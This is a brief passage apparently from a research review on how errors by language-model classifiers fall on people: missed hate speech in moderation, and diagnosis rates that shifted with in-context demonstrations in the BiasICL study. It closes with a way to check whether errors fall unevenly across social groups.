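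In content moderation, missed hate speech leaves its targets exposed to abuse, while false alarms penalize people who wrote something harmless. The four commercial models that Pramanik and colleagues tested missed most of the hateful comments, though the instructions the models were given may have caused this. In medicine, a missed cancer can delay treatment and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. *BiasICL* found that the share of positive diagnoses rose and fell with the share of positive demonstrations, so the choice of demonstrations could shift harm between patients whose cancer is missed and patients who get a false alarm. Both studies tested models on labelled datasets and did not follow what happened to real users or patients.

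Errors concentrated in one class don't necessarily fall more heavily on one social group. One could check by comparing how often the model misses true members of the under-predicted class in each group.
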